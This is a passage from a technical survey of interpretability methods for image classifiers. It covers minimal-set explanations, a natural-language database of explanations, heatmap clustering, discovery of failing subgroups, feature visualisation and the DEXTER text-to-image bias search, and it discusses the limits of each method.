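Some of the common explanations make little sense. Those for ships included "boat and sausage and wreck and sea", and those for satellite pictures of farmland included "fairy" and "coal". The researchers used a language model to judge which concepts were relevant, and many explanations mixed relevant and irrelevant ones. The network probably doesn't look for sausages in ship photographs. The vector for "sausage" may overlap with those for other concepts, as the vectors used in TCAV did. Anyone who finds a strange concept should therefore check it on real images before reporting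 it as a spurious cue.

### When adding an object lowers the score

Both methods assume that restoring an object or concept never weakens the prediction. Vasu and colleagues rely on this when they treat any set that contains a sufficient set as sufficient too. Their results show that the assumption does not always hold. For ViT-B on ADE20K, Fidelity⁻ averaged 1.029, so one minimal set scored higher, on average, than the full photograph. They explain that some objects are evidence for another class, so hiding them raises the score.

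In an image of a bedroom that also contains a sofa, the bed alone might keep 96% of the bedroom score, while the bed and sofa together keep 80% because the sofa is evidence of a living room. "Bed" is still a correct minimal set for the blurred image, but it doesn't follow that any photograph showing a bed will get a high bedroom score.

The study of abductive and contrastive explanations directly tests this assumption. Strictly, an abductive set should preserve the label whichever of the other concepts are erased. With 300 concepts and a set of ten, that would mean checking $2^{290}$ combinations, so the algorithms check only the one in which all the others are erased. To test this shortcut, the researchers took common abductive explanations and restored up to ten random concepts, one at a time. The label stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of the checks, depending on the network and the behaviour.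 The lowest figure was for satellite pictures of rivers that a ResNet-18 mistook for farmland. Restoring concepts changed that label in almost half the checks, so it is too strong to call those explanations "sufficient".

The paper proves that the definition of a contrastive explanation does not depend on this assumption. If erasing part of a set already changes the label, that part is itself a smaller contrastive set. However, two of the three algorithms shrink a set by trying to drop one concept at a time, and this can stop too early. If erasing A, B and C together changes the label, erasing any two of them does not, and erasing A alone does, these algorithms return all three. The other algorithm avoids this error by starting with single concepts and working up to larger sets, but in the experiments it went no further than pairs.

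### Storing explanations in a database

An accurate class formula may still be too long to read. Vasu and Mangannavar (2026) note in *GLARE* that a detailed global explanation can contain thousands of rules, while a user normally wants the answer to one question. Their system stores the minimal sets for individual photographs in a database that people can query in ordinary English. The sets come from applying the method of Vasu and colleagues to a VGG-19 network on ADE20K.

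A language model, Gemma 2 9B, translates the question into SQL, the standard language for database queries. To train it, the researchers wrote 24 query templates and used them to generate 50,000 questions with varied wording. The simplest templates count objects or find the share of a class with a given combination. Others compare two classes, apply thresholds or count absences.

One of their examples is the question "In living room, what objects appear with sculpture?" The model has to recognise that this asks for co-occurrence, that the class is "living room" and that the object is "sculpture". If the database were a single table with one row for each important object in each photograph, the query could look like this:

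```sql
SELECT b.object, COUNT(DISTINCT b.image) AS n
FROM explanations a
JOIN explanations b ON a.image = b.image
WHERE a.class = 'living room'
  AND a.object = 'sculpture'
  AND b.object <> 'sculpture'
GROUP BY b.object
ORDER BY n DESC;
```

The software checks that the query is valid and safe before running it. For this question, the query returned a count for each object, including 12 for wall, 9 for sofa, 8 for cushion and 7 for coffee table. A second language model then summarized the counts in a sentence: sculptures most often appear with walls (80% of the time), followed by sofas (60%). The user also sees three photographs with the important objects highlighted.

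The sentence is easy to misread. If 12 photographs are 80%, there were only 15, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 93%. The other three living rooms almost certainly had walls too, but the database records only the objects that the explanations marked as important. A better answer would be that the wall was also important in 12 of the 15 living rooms where the sculpture was important.

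### How often the translation is right

Vasu and Mangannavar compared the results of the generated queries with the results of correct queries. Their baseline was a program that matches questions against hand-written text patterns.

| Test | Gemma 2 9B | Text patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 500 new questions from the same templates | 95.2% | 74.4% |
| Misspelled words | 79.6% | 48.7% |
| Grammatical errors | 67.9% | 84.3% |
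| Missing words | 42.6% | 39.9% |

Without the special training, the same model got 0.2% right. After the training, a version with 2 billion parameters did as well as the larger one, so the system does not need a powerful model. Most errors came from a few kinds of question. Accuracy was 100% on 18 of the 25 kinds tested, but 49% on the hardest questions about combinations, which require joining the table to itself several times.

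The model also scored 89.6% on a database built from Pascal VOC, with different objects and scenes, after receiving only a list of the new names. This database contained Pascal VOC's annotations instead of explanations of a network, so the result shows that the translation carries over to new vocabulary but not whether the explanations do.

The model did much worse on unfamiliar questions, answering 35.0% of 300 correctly. It correctly answered 45.1% of the questions that reworded a known query, but only 12% of those in informal language and none of the seven with a double negative. It correctly answered 19.5% of the questions that needed a kind of SQL not in the training data.

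Almost all of these queries still ran. When the model has no suitable template, it tends to use the closest one available, which Vasu and Mangannavar describe as "graceful degradation". For an auditor, this is worse than an error message. About 64% of the unfamiliar questions produced a query that ran but returned an incorrect result, which the second model would put into a sentence as fluent as a correct answer. The interface should therefore show the template used, with the class and objects filled in, so that the user can see which question the system answered.

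These tests check only the query result. They do not measure mistakes by the model that writes the final sentence, or whether the system helps users understand the classifier better.

### Correct answers from wrong explanations

A correct query can still misdescribe the classifier, because SQL only counts what is in the database. If an auditor asks what share of bedrooms the network recognises from the wall alone, the published formula gives 4%. If the blurred beds were still recognisable in those photographs, the true figure could be zero. Rephrasing the question or using a better language model would not reveal the error.

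Gaps in the records matter just as much. If the search overlooked the set "stripe and cross" in some photographs, a query about crosses will return too low a number. Questions about absence are especially risky, because a photograph counts as having no sofa if no stored set includes one, even if a large sofa is in the middle of the room. A zero in a table of salient concepts has the same problem.

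If the database also stored each photograph's score when fully blurred and a list of all the objects present, the auditor could ask again for the share of bedrooms explained by the wall, leaving out photographs that kept more than, say, 30% of their score when fully blurred. If the 4% disappeared, the auditor would know that the clause came from the blurring. If it stayed, the auditor could then repaint the walls in some of those photographs and see whether the bedroom score fell.

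## Finding groups of images that the classifier treats differently or gets wrong

The formula for a class can list several sufficient sets, which suggests that a classifier may recognise the same kind of object in different ways. A user can explore this by sorting the images of a class into groups. The labels the classifier assigns are enough to find out whether it uses several strategies for the class, but finding the kinds of image it gets wrong requires correct labels.

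### Clustering heatmaps

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) is a method for finding strategies. It comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The method has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of the class.
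2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 × 20.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and look for groups with few links between them.
4. Inspect the images and heatmaps in each group.

The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which needs white-box access. It divides the class score among the pixels, so that the values $R_p$ add up to the score $f(x)$. Starting from the output, each unit $j$ passes its share back to the units $i$ that fed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

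$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

SpRAy uses spectral clustering to decide how many groups there are. Let $W$ be the matrix of link strengths between heatmaps and $D$ the diagonal matrix of each heatmap's total link strength. The number of zero eigenvalues of $L = D - W$ equals the number of groups with no links between them. For example, four heatmaps in two pairs, each joined by a link of strength 1, give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. There is still a large jump after the second eigenvalue, so the user would inspect two groups.

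### Four ways to recognise a horse

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to the PASCAL VOC horse photographs, some of which carry a copyright watermark. They compared a Fisher vector model with a neural network trained on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC. The Fisher vector model is an older design that summarises local edge patterns and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. The two had almost the same average precision on horses, at 80.5% and 81.6%, so the test results did not reveal a problem.

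The Fisher vector model's heatmaps formed four groups. In one, the model relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other typical riding surroundings. In the other two, one containing portrait photographs and the other landscape ones, it relied on the copyright tag, so one cue produced two clusters, as Hinns and Martens would expect. The neural network's heatmaps formed only one group, and so did the photographs themselves, which is good evidence that the four groups reflect the Fisher vector model and not just the data.

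When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the model changed its label from car to horse. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network. These edits are individual examples, but the Fisher vector model also found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones.

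SpRAy also exposed a problem that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps by hand. Their software had made photographs square by copying the border pixels into the extra space. In aeroplane photographs this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to use them. Filling the space with random noise in these photographs lowered the aeroplane score the most. In photographs of other things, adding plain sky-blue strips raised the score, especially along the top and bottom. This is stronger evidence than the horse edits because the researchers averaged the changes over the whole test set, including about 4,700 photographs without aeroplanes.

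With many images, the groups can be easier to see on a plot, so *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) maps the results of the spectral analysis onto two dimensions. SpRAy works best when a cue is simple and common. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* used it to label groups in small datasets where nearly every image of a class had the spurious cue, and found that it worked poorly with complex features and with such severe imbalance.

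### Grouping images by concept instead of position

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) uses prototypical concept-based explanations to group images that share a cue, wherever it appears in them. The method stops the backward pass at an internal layer and adds up the relevance that reaches each unit across all positions. It treats each unit as a concept and represents each image as a list $\nu$ of these sums, one per unit.

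They then describe the lists for class $k$ as a mixture of bell-shaped clouds, called Gaussians:

$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\,\mathcal{N}(\nu;\,\mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k).$$

Here $\lambda_i^k$ is the share of images in cloud $i$, $\mu_i^k$ is the cloud's centre and $\Sigma_i^k$ describes the cloud's spread. Each centre is a prototype, meaning a typical strategy for the class, and the user sees the image closest to it. The difference $\nu - \mu_i^k$ shows which concepts the network used more or less than usual for a given image. For one flamingo image, the network relied more on water and less on red than it typically did.

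For the ImageNet class "carton", the most characteristic concept was a grey Chinese watermark across the whole image. A cluster far from the prototype contained cats sitting in cartons, and the network used features of the cats to increase its confidence in "carton". The prototypes also revealed labelling errors, such as tigers in the class "tiger cat".

Dreyer and colleagues tested the grouping by pooling images from eight related animal classes, fitting eight prototypes and checking whether new images matched the right one. Using relevance, 56–71% of images did, depending on the network, compared with 25–42% using average activations and 12.5% by chance. Relevance therefore separates strategies better than activation, but many images still ended up in the wrong group.

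The user has to choose the number of prototypes, and Dreyer and colleagues found that prototypes became less stable as their number grew. Estimates of spread are also unreliable with few images. For a layer with 512 units, each covariance matrix $\Sigma$ contains 131,328 different numbers, far too many to estimate from a few hundred photographs. With a sample that small, k-means is safer because it does not estimate the spread, though it did worse in the published tests.

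Finding several strategies does not mean that anything is wrong. For example, close-up and distant photos of flamingos can form separate groups, and the classifier's strategy for each group may be sound.

### An example of a failing group

Suppose a developer has 1,000 correctly labelled photographs of ambulances, and the classifier gets 80 of them wrong, an error rate of 8%. Sixty of the photographs were taken at night, and the classifier gets 24 of those wrong. The error rate is 40% at night and 6% by day. Night photographs make up 6% of the sample but 30% of the errors.

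A simple table would reveal this if somebody had recorded the time of day. Slice discovery is for cases where nobody has recorded the property that matters. In a well-known example, networks trained to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays can come to rely on the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. They then miss patients without a tube, who may not have been treated yet.

### Domino

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, search for failing groups in three steps. They first use CLIP, or a similar model for medical data, to turn each image into a list of numbers $z_i$ that reflects its content. They then fit a mixture model that groups images by content, correct label $y_i$ and assigned label $\hat y_i$ together. The fit maximises

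$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(j)\,P(z_i \mid j)\,P(y_i \mid j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i \mid j)^{\gamma},$$

where $j$ runs over the groups. If $\gamma$ is zero, the method groups images only by how they look. As $\gamma$ increases, it puts more weight on grouping images with the same kind of mistake, such as ambulances labelled as vans.

The last step describes each group. The software averages the CLIP embeddings of the group's images, subtracts the average embedding for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase that best matches the difference. For the ambulances, the subtraction should remove what all ambulances share and leave something like "night". All three steps work with label-only access to the classifier.

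Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with known failing groups, using photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some groups were rare in the training data, some lacked a cue that usually went with the class, and some had many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top-ranked phrase was the group's name or a synonym in 35–41% of cases, depending on the type of group, and the right name was among its top ten phrases in 49–57%.

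The method missed almost two-thirds of the groups, so an empty result doesn't show that the classifier has no weak spots. A much simpler method, which only sorted images by their correct and assigned labels, did better on photographs when the failing group lacked a usual cue. It makes sense to start with this sorting, for example by looking through all the ambulances labelled as vans, before running anything more complicated.

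### Starting from captions

Domino needs a list of candidate phrases. Bias-to-Text, which Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, gets its words from the images instead. A captioning model describes the misclassified images of a class, and a second program extracts the most common keywords. CLIP then scores each keyword $a$ by how much better it matches the wrongly classified images than the correctly classified ones:

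$$s(a) = \mathrm{sim}(a, \mathcal{D}_{\text{wrong}}) - \mathrm{sim}(a, \mathcal{D}_{\text{correct}}).$$

The subtraction removes words that fit every image of the class. In a set of bird pictures where most waterbirds had water behind them, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 for misclassified waterbirds, while "bird" scored −0.09. For a classifier of blond hair, "man" scored 1.06.

The reported correlation between these scores and accuracy on the matching images is −0.95. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both numbers are calculated from the same CLIP similarities. If CLIP misjudged what the images showed, the two would still be correlated.

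A retraining experiment provides better evidence. Kim and colleagues used the keywords to sort the training images into groups, then trained new classifiers to perform well on the group they handled worst. Accuracy for the worst group rose from 47.7% to 90.4% on hair colour and from 62.6% to 90.7% on birds. Training with the true groups gave 90.0% and 89.9%, so the keywords had identified the groups well enough for this purpose.

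Some keywords pointed to mistakes in the labels. In ImageNet, "bee" came up for images labelled "fly" because they showed bees. A user should therefore look at the images before concluding that the classifier is wrong. Captioning models may also describe medical and satellite images poorly, making the keywords of little use.

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to suggest features that misclassified images may lack. It translates the classifier's activations into CLIP's representation, so it needs white-box access. For each class, it subtracts the average for misclassified images from the average for correctly classified ones, and retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences that best match the difference. The sentences come from captions or, for X-rays, from radiologists' reports. GPT-4o reads them and proposes the features. The software then uses text similarity to find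 images without each feature and checks whether their error rate is at least 10% above that of the class.

LADDER identifies what is missing from the images a classifier gets wrong, whereas Bias-to-Text identifies what is in them. For collapsed lungs, accuracy was about 98% on X-rays that LADDER judged to show a chest tube and 31% on the others. However, the same paper reports 60.3% accuracy on patients without tubes for an ordinarily trained network of the same type. The figures may differ because text similarity is an imperfect way to tell which X-rays lack a tube. A user should check a sample of each group by eye before quoting its error rate.

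The language model can also use records stored with the images, which can include information that image-only methods lack, such as a patient's exact age. From the records for a set of mammograms, it suggested testing whether accuracy varied with age. Accuracy for patients aged 70 or over differed from accuracy for the other patients by 19.5 percentage points.

### Groups that arise by chance

Suppose ten of the 1,000 ambulance photographs also show a bicycle, and the classifier gets three of those wrong. That 30% error rate is well above 8%, but even if the true rate were 8%, about 4% of groups of this size would have three or more errors by chance. With only ten photographs, the true error rate for ambulances with bicycles could be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

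A group can still pass a fixed threshold by chance. If LADDER's 10% means percentage points, a group of ten images would qualify with two errors, which happens by chance almost one time in five. The developer should check any group on images kept out of the search, such as half of the sample. If the bicycles were a coincidence, the error rate on the held-out photographs with bicycles should usually fall back towards 8%. If there are too few of these photographs to tell, the developer needs to collect more.

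### Groups with no common meaning and groups that are missing

A method can also return images that have nothing in common except that the classifier gets them wrong. Eyuboglu and colleagues note that earlier methods often did this, and Ghosh and colleagues report the same problem with Domino. People are good at finding patterns, so someone who looks at twenty misclassified ambulances will probably think of a theme. A second person can test a description of that theme by using it to sort new photographs without seeing the classifier's output. If the classifier's error rate is normal on the photographs that fit the description, the description is wrong or too vague.

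A search can't find a group that the sample doesn't contain. If 1% of the ambulances on the road are black, a sample of 300 will include about three, which is too few to form a cluster. If all the photographs come from one sunny city, none of them will show snow. The obvious solution is to collect images from more places. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, instead use generated images to search for failing groups.

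### Descriptions that name a correlate

Even a real and coherent group can have a misleading description. Both PASCAL VOC classifiers were better at recognising horses in photographs with hurdles. The Fisher vector model's heatmaps highlighted the hurdles, but the neural network's highlighted the horse and the rider's knees. Photographs with hurdles often show the horse from the front in mid-jump, and that view, rather than the hurdles, may have helped the network. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found the keyword "cave" for misclassified wardrobes in photographs from low-income countries. The photographs contained no caves, but the wardrobes were often in dark places.

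The chest tubes could be misleading in the same way. Doctors often leave a small collapse to heal without a tube, and a small collapse is harder to see. Some of the errors on patients without tubes may therefore come from the size of the collapse, and a network whose predictions did not depend on tubes would still make them.

When two explanations are possible, the user can split the group by both. In the ambulance example, many of the night photographs might also be blurred, because cameras need longer exposures in the dark:

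| | Errors in sharp photographs | Errors in blurred photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 40 of 910 (4%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |
| Night | 2 of 20 (10%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |

"Ambulances at night" accurately describes a group with a high error rate, but most of the difference in error rate comes from blur. Adding sharp night photographs to the training data would probably fix very little. Running the classifier on blurred copies of some of the sharp daytime photographs would show whether blur alone is enough to cause the errors.

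## Explaining a classifier without sample images

An auditor may receive a classifier's weights without any images, perhaps because the training images are confidential medical scans. The auditor can still construct an image that gets the highest possible score for a class and see what it contains. Researchers call this activation maximisation or, particularly when the target is an internal unit rather than a class, feature visualisation.

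### Following the gradient to a picture

Simonyan and colleagues looked for the image $I$ that solves

$$\max_I\; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2,$$

where $S_c$ is the score for class $c$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty on extreme pixel values. The network's weights stay fixed and the pixels change. With a step size $\eta$, each step is

$$I \leftarrow I + \eta\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} - 2\lambda I\right).$$

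They started from an image of zeros and added the average training image at the end, whereas later methods usually start from random noise.

The penalty, or regulariser, stops the pixel values from growing without limit. For a linear classifier with weights $w_c$, the best image is $w_c/2\lambda$, which is a picture of the weights. A deep network has many local optima, so different starting points can give different pictures.

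Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw class score because a class's probability can rise without any new evidence for that class. If a picture scores 5 for ambulance and 3 for moving van, and these are the only classes, the ambulance probability is 0.88. Lowering the van score to −1 raises the ambulance probability to 0.998, although the picture looks no more like an ambulance.

### Why raw results are unreadable

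An image optimized with only a weak penalty is usually full of fine, meaningless patterns that the network scores very highly. *Feature Visualization* (2017) traces part of the problem to layers that skip or pool positions, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Another cause is that the training data doesn't cover most possible images.

Researchers have tried three main remedies. One is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, though this also suppresses real edges. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. The third is to restrict the search to images that a generator can produce.

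*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used a generator that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image. The search follows the gradient from the classifier back through the image to the code, and changes only the code. The resulting images looked almost like photographs. The image for "lawn mower" contained grass, which suggested that the network had learned to use grass to recognize lawn mowers. A real photograph of a mower on a lawn could not show this.

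However, the grass could come from the generator. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. They cut the altered images into shuffled quarters for one network, swapped the colour channels for another and blurred the images for a third. The same generator then produced cut-up objects, false colours and washed-out details for the altered classes. It can therefore show features that it did not learn from ordinary photographs, at least when they affect a whole class. The test does not show whether a subtle cue would also appear.

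Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best-looking images, and found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated its unit. The images also do not necessarily show what separates two classes, since those for Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable.

### How far people can use the pictures

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether synthetic feature visualizations help people predict a network's activations. Ten participants saw reference images for one feature map in Inception-V1 and chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with real photographs (chance was 50%), and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with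 photographs.

These figures are close to a best case, because one photograph in each pair activated the feature map very strongly and the other very weakly. Another problem, raised in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), is that people can sometimes rule out the wrong answer without understanding the feature when the references include images that barely activate it. A second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, with 23 people, avoided this problem in one condition by showing a single strongly activating reference. Accuracy was 65% when that reference was a synthetic image and 73% when it was a photograph.

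In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) generated a picture for each of nine classes of tissue that a transformer had learned to recognise, and asked four pathologists to name the tissue. Agreement between the pathologists, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for real scans and 0.31 for the generated pictures. If specialists disagree about which tissue a picture shows, an auditor is unlikely to find a subtle spurious cue in it.

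Newer methods produce clearer pictures. *VITAL* (2025) reports that 58 participants found its images easier to understand than those of an earlier method. But the method guides its search with statistics from real images, so it does not suit a user who has none. For many classifiers, such a user could instead use photographs from a public collection. The results of Borowski and colleagues suggest that these would be more useful than synthetic images.

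### When the pictures mislead

The owner of a classifier can also make its visualisations show whatever they like. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2023) presents a circuit of six units that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a doughnut when visualised. One unit is a small classifier that tells photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy and switches the circuit between the two behaviours. Altering every visualisation in the last layer of Inception-V1 this way reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could use the same method to hide its classifier's dependence on blue sky.

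Synthetic pictures can also mislead when nobody has manipulated the network. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations from each class's synthetic picture with those from real photographs of the class. Through the first two-thirds of Inception-V1, the synthetic picture was about as different from those photographs as photographs of unrelated classes were, and the similarity rose only in the last third. A picture can therefore get a high "cat" score by activating largely different units from those that respond to real cats.

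Geirhos and colleagues also prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing a unit's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring images and their scores guarantees no better prediction for a new image than guessing the midpoint. Two units can share both images and still differ on everything in between. This is a worst-case result, and participants in the earlier experiments did predict real units better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures for exploration, not confirmation.

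### Searching over prompts

*Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) replaced the older generator with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture that fits a text prompt. The method adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt until the pictures get a high score for a given class. It draws new noise at every step so that the prompt works for many pictures instead of one.

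For the class "bee", Nguyen and colleagues' generator produced images of bees, but DiffExplainer produced images of flowers. For "dog sled", DiffExplainer produced images of dogs, snow and trees without a sled. A picture of flowers that the classifier labels "bee" is direct evidence that flowers can be enough for that label, whereas a picture of a bee would not show that the bee was necessary.

Pennisi and colleagues also used the pictures to judge features automatically. They used SalientImageNet, where people have labelled the five most important internal features of each class as core (part of the object) or spurious. The software labelled a feature spurious if a segmentation model found too little of the object in the feature's pictures. For animals, these labels matched the human ones more than 80% of the time in classes where all five features were core or all five were spurious. In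 mixed classes, agreement was about 50%. The researchers attribute this to the human labels, but the sample was balanced so that half of the features in mixed classes were spurious, which means random guessing would also produce about 50% agreement.

The search sometimes got stuck and gave unclear images, depending on its random start. The optimised prompt also might not match any real words, so the user still has to interpret the pictures.

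### How DEXTER works

DEXTER, which Carnemolla and colleagues published in October 2025, searches over real words and adds a written report. It works as follows:

1. The user chooses a sentence with blanks, such as "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___".
2. The software places a learned prompt, a list of 768 adjustable numbers, in front of the sentence. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, then scores every entry in its vocabulary for each blank.
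3. The software picks one word per blank, using a technique called Gumbel-softmax that still lets gradients through.
4. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, draws a picture from the completed sentence.
5. The classifier scores the picture. Back-propagation carries the gradient back to the 768 numbers, which are all that the search changes.
6. For a report, the search runs for up to 5,000 rounds and collects 50 pictures that the classifier assigns to the class. GPT-4o mini, a vision-language model, writes a one-sentence caption for each.
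7. A second instance of GPT-4o mini reads the captions, lists the features they share and gives a verdict on whether the class is biased.

The search takes about ten minutes per class. The model that writes the report receives only the captions, so it cannot mention details they leave out.

In early experiments, the search was slow or failed to converge. The gradient shrank as it passed back through the classifier, several drawing steps, the text encoder, the choice of words and BERT, until it was too small to change the learned prompt much.

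Carnemolla and colleagues therefore added a second, auxiliary loss with a shorter path. For each blank, the software remembers the word whose pictures have scored best on average, and trains the prompt to make BERT predict that word. The total loss for class $c$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log f_c(x) - \sum_i \log s_i(y_i),$$

where $f_c(x)$ is the classifier's probability for the picture $x$, $y_i$ is the remembered word for blank $i$, and $s_i(y_i)$ is the probability that BERT gives it. The second term does not involve the image, so its gradient passes only through BERT.

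If pictures containing "snow" have had the highest average probability for "dog sled" so far, the auxiliary loss makes BERT more likely to choose "snow" again, though the first term can still favour another word. Averaging reduces the influence of a single picture that happens to get a high probability.

### Whether the prompts activate the classifier

To test the prompts, the researchers took 15 SalientImageNet classes whose five main features were all spurious and 15 whose five main features were all core. They generated 100 images from each prompt. The table shows the percentage of images that the classifier, a ResNet-50, assigned to the intended class.

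| Prompt | Spurious-feature classes | Core-feature classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1% | 86.4% |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2% | 78.5% |
| Caption of DiffExplainer's pictures | 33.2% | 47.7% |
| DEXTER without the auxiliary loss | 15.5% | 8.1% |
| DEXTER | 63.0% | 87.9% |

The auxiliary loss was essential, raising the overall average from 11.8% to 75.4%. But DEXTER's prompts did little better than the class name alone on the core-feature classes. They did better on the spurious-feature classes, as one would expect if the prompts add surroundings that the classifier uses. Because there were only 15 classes and the results varied widely between them, this advantage could be partly chance.

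In the first part of a study, 100 online workers compared pictures generated by DEXTER and DiffExplainer with the regions that SalientImageNet highlights in real photographs. They more often judged DEXTER's pictures similar in meaning or context, and DiffExplainer's similar in shape, colour or texture. They chose "none" less often for DEXTER than for DiffExplainer. An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on a texture might therefore learn more from DiffExplainer.

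### Birds, hair and faces

For a classifier trained on Waterbirds, the set of bird pictures from the previous section, DEXTER found the words "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds, and "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds. All of these words describe backgrounds. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, its words for blond hair were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl", which fits the small number of blond men in the training images.

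The researchers then used these words to train new classifiers in the same way as Bias-to-Text. Accuracy for the worst group reached 91.3% on CelebA and 90.5% on Waterbirds, about the same as with Bias-to-Text's keywords. DEXTER found its words without images, but training the classifiers needed both the images and their true labels.

For the written reports, the researchers trained two classifiers on FairFaces, a collection of face photographs, to tell people aged 20–29 from people aged 50–59. They trained one on balanced data and planted a bias in the other by including too many men in the younger class and too many women in the older one. DEXTER wrote a report on each class of each classifier, and all four verdicts were roughly right, which would happen one time in 16 by guessing.

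The details are less convincing. The report on the biased classifier's younger class discusses skin tone and idealised facial features before saying that a "slight focus" on men could suggest a bias. The captioning instructions may explain this order, because they tell the model to describe any person's ethnicity and age but do not mention gender. An auditor who did not know about the planted bias might well have investigated skin tone first.

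In the second part of the worker study, participants rated the four reports about 4 out of 5 on average. However, the questionnaire told them whether the classifier had a gender bias and asked if the report identified this correctly. The ratings show that people could find the right answer in the report when they already knew it.

The DEXTER paper also compares the system's reports with reports that the same system wrote from the real training images. The similarity scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.92. These scores are weak evidence of accuracy, because two reports by the same model, on the same class and in the same format, would probably be similar anyway.

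### What "data-free" leaves out

Carnemolla and colleagues call DEXTER "data-free" because the user supplies no images or labels. DEXTER still needs the classifier's gradients, so it requires white-box access. A user who can access only the classifier's scores would need a method like UNBOX.

DEXTER also depends on BERT, CLIP's text encoder, Stable Diffusion and GPT-4o mini, all trained on large datasets. It can therefore find only cues that can be described in its vocabulary and generated by Stable Diffusion. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls the text prompt an "information bottleneck". A text prompt would probably not capture a faint scanner mark in medical images, for example.

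Their alternative steers the diffusion model directly with the activation of an internal feature, without words. It aims to draw images from the distribution

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is how likely the image is under the generator, $s(x)$ is the activation and $\beta$ sets the strength of the steering. The formula also shows how a tendency of the generator can look like a property of the classifier. Suppose $s$ is an ambulance score and 80% of the generator's ambulance pictures have a blue sky. If the sky has no effect on the score, 80% of the steered pictures will still have one. If a blue sky adds 1 to the score and $\beta = 1$, the share rises to about 92%. Only the difference between 80% and 92% comes from the classifier, and a report based on the steered pictures alone would mention blue sky in both cases.

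DEXTER has the same problem, although it does not sample from exactly this distribution. Carnemolla and colleagues ran it on four ImageNet classifiers and found a bias for baseball players in all of them. They attribute this bias to the training data, but a tendency of Stable Diffusion or GPT-4o mini could produce the same result.

They ran two tests of the borrowed models' influence. In the first, they started the search with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and the final prompts worked as well as before. This shows that the search can recover from a bad start, but both runs used the same generator, so its tendencies would affect them equally.

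In the second test, they added visual cues from each report to the prompt "a picture of a" followed by the class name. The average share of pictures that the classifier assigned to the class rose from 64.7% to 81.1%. The share rose for 20 of the 30 classes and fell for three, including "rifle", where adding people in dark clothing lowered it from 85% to 68%.

Some of these gains may come from better drawing. Adding "ice hockey gameplay" to "a picture of a puck" raised the share from 0% to 79%, perhaps because Stable Diffusion had been drawing the wrong kind of puck. Better drawing is less likely to explain the result for "space bar", because framed artworks are not part of a keyboard, yet adding "grid layouts with framed artworks and black-and-white imagery" raised the share from 6% to 57%.

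A user can estimate the generator's contribution to the report by generating 50 pictures from the class name alone, without steering, and captioning them with the same model DEXTER uses. If blue sky is as common in these captions as in DEXTER's, its presence in the report is not evidence that the classifier uses it. The classifier might still use it, so the user should also compare the ambulance scores of the unsteered pictures with and without blue sky. Even a clear difference would apply only to generated pictures, so the user would still need some real photographs to confirm it.

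## Testing a hypothesis by generating or editing images

Suppose an auditor has found that a classifier usually labels vehicles with an orange stripe as ambulances. To test whether the stripe itself raises the ambulance score, the auditor can change only the stripe in each photograph and run the classifier again. Image-editing models can make most of these changes automatically, and some systems also propose the hypotheses to test.

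### Why an association is not enough

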